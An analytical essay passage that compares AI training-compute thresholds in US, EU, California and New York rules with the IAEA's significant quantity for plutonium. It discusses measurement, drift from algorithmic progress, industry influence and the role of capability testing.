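President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first of the AI compute thresholds. It required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which no publicly known model had then reached. The figure was interim, to be used until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The order set a lower figure, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, much as the IAEA has a different SQ for each class of material. Both interim figures were still in place when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

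The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches the most advanced models. Its developer must then test it, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, still gives the figure as 10^25. It states that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" (a form of secondary legislation) to amend the figure when technical change, such as algorithmic improvements, makes this necessary.

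EU lawmakers reopened the Act this year but did not change the threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, where the threshold is set. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of that reform. The Commission can change the number without new legislation. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest their classification. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that seven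 months later it had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass 10^25.

The Commission did raise a different threshold, the one that determines which models count as general-purpose. It proposed about 10^22 operations in a 2025 consultation draft, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the figure was 10^23 in the final guidelines that July.

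California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year but can only recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. SAGSI has a similar role at the IAEA, where it reviews the significant quantities but does not decide whether to change them. An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by having a state agency update its definition by regulation every year.

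New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect but kept the compute threshold. The legislature's version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The technology industry had also pressed for changes, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendments of March 2026 replaced the cost test with California's revenue test.

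| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Commerce Department, while the order lasted | Never changed, revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | European Commission | Unchanged, France and Germany want it higher |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | European Commission | Raised from 10^22 between draft and final text |
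| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature, on a department's advice | Unchanged |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Legislature | Unchanged, cost test replaced by a revenue test |

The most prominent request for a lower threshold has come from a developer, Anthropic. Its proposed 10^25 would cut the threshold tenfold in California and New York and leave it unchanged in the EU.

### Nuclear comparisons so far

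Writers on AI often borrow from nuclear safeguards, mainly to work out how governments could verify an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this literature. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training to uranium enrichment, since both need an input that is hard to produce and that governments could track. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) comes closer to the SQ by describing how IAEA inspectors sample containers at random and why they accept a detection probability of 90–95%.

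Nobody seems to have used the history of the 8 kg figure as a precedent for compute thresholds, so the comparison that follows doesn't draw on an established literature.

### A number that officials can measure

Lawmakers chose compute for much the same reason that the IAEA counts kilograms. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one of six outside studies that the Joint Research Centre (2025) published for the Commission, describe two ways to estimate it. One starts from the hardware: the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of the peak speed actually achieved, typically 20–60%. The other starts from the model:

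C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters in use at each step and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can disagree by a factor of two. An error that large would make plutonium accounting useless, since even 1% is too much at a plant like Rokkasho. It matters far less for a compute threshold, because if algorithms improve sixfold a year, a factor of two equals less than five months of progress. Large reprocessing plants could not meet a tighter SQ, but lowering a compute threshold would not make the counting harder, because a run of 10^24 operations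 is as easy to count as one of 10^26.

Regulators find it difficult to decide which operations to count toward a compute threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest including all computation that directly contributes to updating the finished model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They warn that any definition encourages developers to design their training around it. This differs from the nuclear case, where a plant's operator may hide plutonium but cannot redesign it to reduce its mass.

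Regulators also depend heavily on what developers report. The Commission could ask for both estimates and investigate if they differed by more than a factor of ten, but false figures that were consistent with each other would pass. It would need other sources, such as cloud companies' records or whistleblowers, to find undeclared runs. Even the IAEA, which has inspectors, learned from Iraq how much can go on outside declared sites.

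Kilograms of nuclear material are also a better proxy than compute, because every plutonium bomb needs plutonium, whatever the right minimum is. Compute only correlates with capability, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation has weakened for pretraining compute.

### Interim figures that stay

The IAEA adopted the SQ provisionally in 1977 and still uses it. The threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's executive order was also meant to be temporary, but California and New York both adopted it after Trump revoked the order. Neither state copied the order's lower threshold for biological models, which addressed a danger that a single threshold for general-purpose models misses.

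Other governments may treat these thresholds as a starting point. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the thresholds in existing laws set a precedent for treaties. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* says that California's department must consider international standards in its yearly review. Considering those standards is sensible for companies that operate in many countries, but it gives each government a reason to wait for the others.

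Compute thresholds are less settled among researchers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for an international agreement. Four leave the threshold open, and the other four would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold spread. The nuclear experts of 1994 disagreed about whether 8 kg should become 4 kg or 1 kg, a fourfold difference.

Three years is also too short a time to show that a number has become permanent. The EU changed its draft figure for general-purpose AI models by a factor of ten in a few months. So far, governments seem to find it easier to change a compute threshold before they adopt it than afterwards.

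### Who pays, and who has a say

A lower threshold would mean more work in both cases. The IAEA would have to test more cans at each visit, and an AI regulator would have to assess more models, though nobody knows how many. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals together spanned 25 to 2,007 models.

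They treat the regulator's capacity as a legitimate reason to choose a higher threshold. This is more candid than the IAEA's position, in which cost influenced a number that is supposed to describe the material needed for a bomb. But Article 51 refers to the state of the art and does not mention staffing. If the Commission raised the threshold because it had too few evaluators, the number would no longer mean what the law says it means, and the SQ has the same problem.

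Regulated parties have influence in both systems. Inspected states sit on the IAEA's Board. In AI, France and Germany have companies to protect, and industry pressure preceded the changes in New York. AI developers also control much of the evidence. Erben and colleagues worry that companies could time their disclosures to shift a threshold, for example by revealing a very large training run just before a review.

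Anthropic's request for a lower threshold does not fit this pattern. No reprocessing company is known to have asked for a smaller SQ. A large AI developer may gain from rules that burden smaller rivals more, or it may believe the danger is real. Either way, the AI industry's interests are more divided than those of the plutonium business were in 1994.

### Secrecy and ignorance

The nuclear-weapon states know from their own tests how little plutonium a bomb requires, and they did not reply when Blix asked about the IAEA's definitions. With AI, perhaps no one knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training above 10^24 operations. Its drafters would prefer a limit on capabilities, but they write that no one can confidently predict, before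 training, what a new model will be able to do.

Lawmakers have had to set thresholds based on existing models. The draft treaty's threshold of 10^24 operations is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. Erben and colleagues say the EU's threshold of 10^25 was probably meant to capture the most advanced models of its time. The significant quantity had a firmer basis, because the UN's experts were estimating how much material a weapon of known power would need.

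AI companies do hold one relevant secret, which is how efficient their algorithms have become. A regulator is better placed to obtain it than Blix was, because he could only ask, whereas the Commission has the legal power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. Erben and colleagues also suggest that the authorities pay for their own ablation studies, in which researchers retrain a model without a particular improvement to measure its contribution. Such experiments are prohibitively expensive at the scale of the leading models, so a regulator would probably have to rely on smaller ones, which may understate the gain.

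### A gap that keeps growing

If Cochran and Paine are right, the SQ for plutonium was eight times too high on the day the IAEA adopted it. A compute threshold that was exactly right on its first day would reach the same error after t years, where 6^t = 8:

t = ln 8 ÷ ln 6 = 2.08 ÷ 1.79 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.1 a year, the lowest of the recent central estimates, a compute threshold would take about 34 months to be off by as much as critics say the SQ is. The EU's threshold dates from 2023. In the three years since, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of 9 at the low rate and 216 at the high one. Even on the low estimate, the EU's threshold is already off by a larger factor than critics claim for the SQ.

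The nuclear gap was not completely fixed, because 8 kg became harder to defend as knowledge of weapon design spread. But the IAEA could close most of it with a single decision. An AI regulator would have to keep deciding, and the error that builds up between decisions depends on how long they take:

| Time between corrections | Drift at 2.1× a year | Drift at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4× | 2.4× |
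| One year | 2.1× | 6× |
| Two years | 4.4× | 36× |

Erben and colleagues recommend a review every six months. California's review is annual, and the legislature has to act on the advice, so a realistic guess is that corrections would come two years apart. A formula that lowered the threshold automatically would avoid the delay, but lawmakers would have to choose the rate in advance.

### No known minimum

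Physics limits how wrong the SQ can be. A nuclear explosion requires some minimum amount of plutonium, and even the IAEA's harshest critics estimate that a one-kiloton explosion takes about 1 kg. If the agency adopted that figure, it might never need to revise it.

Nobody has found a comparable minimum for compute. The proposal for a treaty banning training above 10^24 operations describes certain amounts of hardware as apparently safe "at least when using AI algorithms from mid-2025". A treaty body would monitor training runs from 10^22 operations upwards, a hundredth of the banned level, and adjust the thresholds as it learned more. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a developer could, after about two years and seven months, train a model below the monitoring threshold that matched the strongest one the treaty originally allowed. At 2.1 times a year, this would take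 a little over six years.

A regulator could therefore keep lowering the threshold until it reached ordinary computing. A run of 10^22 operations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The drafters consider that too much computing for a hobbyist to use by accident. A run of 10^20 operations would need only one of these chips. At some point a compute threshold would no longer be a practical way to single out dangerous projects, and governments would need another rule.

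Models can also be copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that nothing in nuclear proliferation corresponds to the release of a model's weights, its trained parameters. Once the weights are released, anyone with moderate skill can use the model without repeating the training. Eight kilograms of lost plutonium is enough for about one bomb, but any number of people can use a published model, so a threshold that misses the model also misses every copy.

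### What happens below the threshold

A state with 7 kg of plutonium has less than one SQ, but the material is still under safeguards, so the SQ does not determine which plutonium the rules cover.

Unlike the SQ, a compute threshold decides who has duties. Under California's SB 53, a developer whose largest run used 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer, whatever its models can do. An error in a compute threshold is therefore more serious than the same error in the SQ. IAEA inspectors have some chance of noticing a loss of 4 kg, but SB 53 does not require anyone to examine a model below the threshold.

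The same feature makes lowering a compute threshold more disruptive than lowering an SQ. A smaller SQ would tighten checks in countries that already have inspectors and national authorities to handle them. A lower compute threshold would bring in developers the law did not previously cover, some of them small companies or research institutions without compliance staff. They would reasonably ask why their latest model, no larger than the last, now needs a safety evaluation.

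California's revenue test reduces this problem. If the state cut its threshold to 10^25, a new developer with revenues under $500 million would mainly have to publish a transparency report with each new model. The costly duties would still fall only on large companies, so lowering the threshold would cost less there than in a system with one set of duties for everybody. But the revenue test also exempts a small company with a very capable model from the strictest rules, wherever the threshold is set.

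### The case for raising the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU instead raise its threshold to 10^26. They think 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but they weigh this against the regulator's limited capacity and society's ability to adapt. A capability that was dangerous when new may matter less once people have defences against it. They would lower the threshold only as a "last resort".

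Adaptation has no real nuclear counterpart, since nobody has suggested that cities have become better at withstanding a one-kiloton bomb. The argument that society can adapt to AI is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, where attackers may keep the advantage.

The choice also depends on what the threshold is for. The SQ refers to something fixed, one nuclear explosive. The EU's term "high impact capabilities" is relative, since it means matching the most advanced models of the time. A law meant to cover the most advanced models should raise its threshold as they use more compute, but one meant to address a particular danger, such as help with making a weapon, has to lower it as algorithms improve. One number cannot serve both purposes, and the gap between the thresholds they require grows every year. If the EU raised its threshold fourfold a year to keep up with the growth of training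 runs, and algorithms improved sixfold a year, the effective compute of the most capable model below the threshold would grow 24-fold a year.

The case for a threshold of 10^26 has weakened since 2025, even for a law aimed at the leaders. Erben and colleagues assumed that training compute was growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, though they stressed the uncertainty. They said thresholds would need to be lower if efficiency were growing faster, and Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models suggests that it now is. A threshold of 10^26 would free most of Anthropic's 2026 models from the EU's presumption, while still covering any older model whose training was inefficient enough to exceed it.

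Their suggestion of tying the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it one order of magnitude below the largest known run, has the same weakness. If the largest run is now about 10^27, as Greenblatt guessed for Mythos, the threshold would be 10^26 and would miss the same Claude models.

The complaint about ordinary models is still fair. GPT-4, from 2023, exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25, and fully evaluating a model no better than GPT-4 would be a poor use of a regulator's time in 2026. But the Act already allows a developer to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. A quick and predictable procedure for such requests, which seems to be what Bengio and others had in mind, would exempt weak models while still covering strong ones.

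### Capability tests beside compute

A more direct approach is to test what models can do, which EU law already provides for. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. California and New York define a frontier model by compute alone.

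Tests can catch what a count of operations misses, such as a small model distilled from a large one. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, criticises the EU AI Act's compute thresholds as "unidimensional" and a departure from technology-neutral rules (CERRE, 2025). A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, accepts compute thresholds for now but asks for a capabilities-based alternative.

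The same paper explains why tests cannot yet replace compute. Models soon reach the top scores on most benchmarks, new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and there are no standard methods. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, but a regulator cannot test a model until it exists. A high score is not itself a danger, and Erben and colleagues consider the relation between capabilities and systemic risk poorly understood. If developers could choose between the two measures, they would presumably pick whichever exempted them.

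Compute thresholds and model tests work better in sequence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. The threshold would then decide only which models need testing, and the results would decide which developers take on the heavier duties. It makes sense to set the threshold low, because missing a dangerous model is worse than running some unnecessary tests. The threshold would still loosen every year, but a regulator could leave a wide margin. Testing would be expensive, since hundreds of models may already exceed 10^25 FLOP, and the expense would be bearable only if the first round of tests were short and developers ran them themselves.

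The IAEA's experience is a warning about adding new methods while leaving the old number in place, since the agency later cited those methods in reply to people who wanted a lower SQ. Erben and colleagues argue similarly that the EU's threshold need not be perfect because the Commission can classify models in other ways. But the Commission can only classify models it knows about, and officials would have to notice a model below 10^25 operations themselves because the threshold would not alert them to it.
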